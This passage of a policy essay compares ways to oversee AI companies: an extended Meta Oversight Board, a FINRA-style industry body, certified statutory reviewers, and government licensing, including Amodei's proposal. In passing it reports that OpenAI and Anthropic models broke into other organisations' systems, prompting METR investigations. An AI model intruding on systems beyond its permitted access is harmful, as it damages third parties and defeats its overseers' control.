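The Board has been looking for such a relationship with AI companies. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) argued that AI companies should learn from the older industry's experience, and Carozza told Engadget the same month that the Board had held "really preliminary" conversations with other technology companies. In April 2026 Engadget reported, citing an unnamed source, that some AI companies had privately signalled they would be open to working with the Board, though none has said so publicly.

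A company that wanted to hire the Board would need Meta's consent, because the Board's legal documents would have to change. The Board raised this with Meta in autumn 2025. By late May 2026 Meta had not moved forward, according to Quartz (2026), which cited Engadget. Meta had agreed fairly readily to an earlier change that let the trust fund Appeals Centre Europe, but that change did not involve helping a competitor.

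Meta could plausibly hesitate about the Board advising other AI companies, because its staff have briefed Board members on unpublished details of its moderation systems and it now competes with those companies. Accounting firms that audit rival companies manage a similar conflict by using separate teams with strict duties of confidentiality. The Board would find it hard to separate its members this way because all of them review each panel's draft decision. A new organisation with its own members, an option Platformer reported in April, would solve more of the problem than new rules for the existing Board.

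Without Meta's agreement, the Oversight Board has turned to work that needs no permission. It is preparing industry-wide guidance on chatbots for teenagers, and its *Governing Chatbots for 13* asks for public comments on that guidance. On 1 October it addressed an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). These publications may persuade some companies, but none has promised even to reply.

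A lack of demand from companies may be a bigger obstacle than Meta. In the podcast discussion *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Klonick recalled that TikTok and other platforms had considered creating boards but decided their reputations were not bad enough to need one. Yoshino agreed that Meta's Board was "born out of utter crisis" and feared that AI companies would also wait for a crisis before creating boards. Events in 2026 suggest that even a crisis may not be enough. After their models broke into other organisations' systems, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training and invited METR to investigate, but neither set up a board.

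### Three ways to build a review body

A review body could belong to one company, to the industry, or to a system created by law. The table compares the three designs.

| | One company's body | Shared industry body | Private reviewers under a statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest example | Oversight Board | FINRA, for American stockbrokers | EU dispute settlement bodies |
| Who pays | The company | The member companies | The companies, through fees |
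| Who can end it | The company, by not renewing it | The members, or the government if it supervises the body | Lawmakers; a regulator can remove a single reviewer |
| Why a company would obey | It promised to | Membership rules, if joining is compulsory | The law, if it gives rulings force |
| Evidence | What the company agrees to share | What the members' rules require | What the law requires |

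One company can act fastest, since it needs nobody else's agreement. Yoshino told Frazier and colleagues that before joining the Board he kept asking whether its decisions were binding, because he didn't want to be a "heat shield" for Meta. He now thinks its advice has had more effect than its rulings, many of which corrected obvious mistakes. Klonick said that senior people at Meta who had tried to kill the Board had come round to it, partly because it worked through difficult questions for the policy team. An AI company might come to value a panel for the same reason, though its staff would probably like the panel less if it delayed their product.

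Expertise is also a problem for a single company's panel. Frazier doubted that any group could have the knowledge, time and resources to judge the largest decisions about AI. Judges rely on expert witnesses, but they hear from both sides. If the company employs nearly everyone who understands the model, the panel needs its own technical staff or an outside evaluator whose job is to argue against release.

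A shared body would reduce the problem of rivalry, because every member would face the same delays. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body in July 2026, modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. Within days Bloomberg reported that the White House and the Treasury were reviewing a version of the idea. Three specialists discussed its weaknesses in *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026).

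Elham Tabassi, who used to advise the US standards agency on AI, argued that nobody yet has a settled way to measure what frontier models can do, so the new body would have to "build the ruler and use it both at the same time". She also expected companies to train their models to pass its tests, and the public to assume that a model that passed was safe. Her worry about gaming seems right, and is a reason to keep some tests secret and change them often. But the lack of settled measures is not a decisive reason to wait. The United States began requiring evidence that new drugs were safe in 1938, ten years before the first famous modern randomised trial.

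Member companies' secrets would be harder to protect. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, warned that hostile governments would try to steal unpublished information from such a body. Members would also worry about competitors learning their secrets. The body would need full-time reviewers with no ties to any member, and the companies' representatives on its governing board would have to stay out of individual reviews.

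The most serious danger in this design is capture, where an organisation comes to serve the companies it should control, because the companies would pay for the body and help write its rules. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations said that other countries would not trust standards shaped only by the US government and American companies. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compared four open letters on AI oversight from that year and found that relatively few people had signed more than one. His organisation helped lead the project behind one of the letters, which 84 people and groups signed, mostly from outside the rich West. Its signatories gave more weight to human rights and inequality than the AI companies' employees did, and an industry body could easily leave such people out.

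A statute could let a regulator certify private reviewers and require developers to use one before a major release. In the EU, platforms can ignore the rulings of certified bodies and often send those bodies no evidence. To avoid these problems, an AI law would have to penalise companies that withheld evidence and forbid a release until the reviewer had reported. It would also have to settle who could overrule the reviewer, presumably the regulator and then a court.

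Who chooses the reviewer matters as much as who certifies it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter from people who would do some of this work, sets out sensible rules for evaluators inside AI companies. Under these rules, a developer should not own the evaluators, pay them according to their findings or give them other significant business. It should also use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. But the developer could still rehire the most agreeable ones. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could shop around for the best rating on their mortgage securities. If the regulator assigned reviewers and set their fees, being lenient would not win them more work.

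Reviewers under any of these designs would depend on employees who can talk to them freely. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, that OpenAI had fired them abruptly and that former colleagues were now afraid to work openly with outside experts. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Accounts of the dismissals differ, and this one comes from the people dismissed. But if staff are unsure what they may tell a reviewer, a legal right to inspect documents will be much less useful, because reviewers often need someone inside to tell them which documents matter.

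### What governments can already do

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order had called for a voluntary framework for testing models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes the Anthropic episode and concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

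No private body has constrained a technology company this clearly. Anthropic had already released the models, which were its most advanced, and it could not simply put them back on sale. If such models bring in $10.9 million a day, the figure from the earlier example of a delayed release, 19 days off sale would cost about $207 million. Facing a loss of that size, Anthropic might not have kept a voluntary promise to a panel.

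The government's process is weak on transparency, which is the Oversight Board's greatest strength. The Board publishes its reasons, but in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Nguyen said in August that the testing dealt only with cybersecurity, so it would not cover the risk of biological weapons. Officials can also have motives other than safety. Earlier in 2026, the Department of Defense classified Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after Amodei resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The founding Board member writing in Just Security noted that some commentators saw this as political retaliation.

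In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei proposed establishing such power by law. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators into their offices. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan would cover training and internal use, which a panel that reviewed only public launches would miss.

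David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The criticism has some merit. Anthropic can afford lawyers, risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small company can, and it would influence the rules because officials would need its expertise. If the law covered too many developers, it could protect the largest ones from competition.

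But parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic more than its smaller rivals. A company that must wait before using its best model for research gives the companies behind it time to catch up, and the power to block training matters most to those who train the largest models. Whether the plan would amount to capture depends mostly on details, such as how large a developer must be before the law applies and whether companies can choose their evaluators. The charge of capture applies at least as well to an industry-funded body modeled on FINRA, and the administration that Sacks advises was reportedly considering one.

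Amodei's plan would also give officials the power to block models, which they could misuse. Lawmakers could require them to publish their reasons, with dangerous details removed, and let the company appeal quickly to a court. Outside reviewers could publish their findings before officials decided. Officials would then have to explain why they blocked a model that the reviewers considered safe or approved one that the reviewers considered dangerous.
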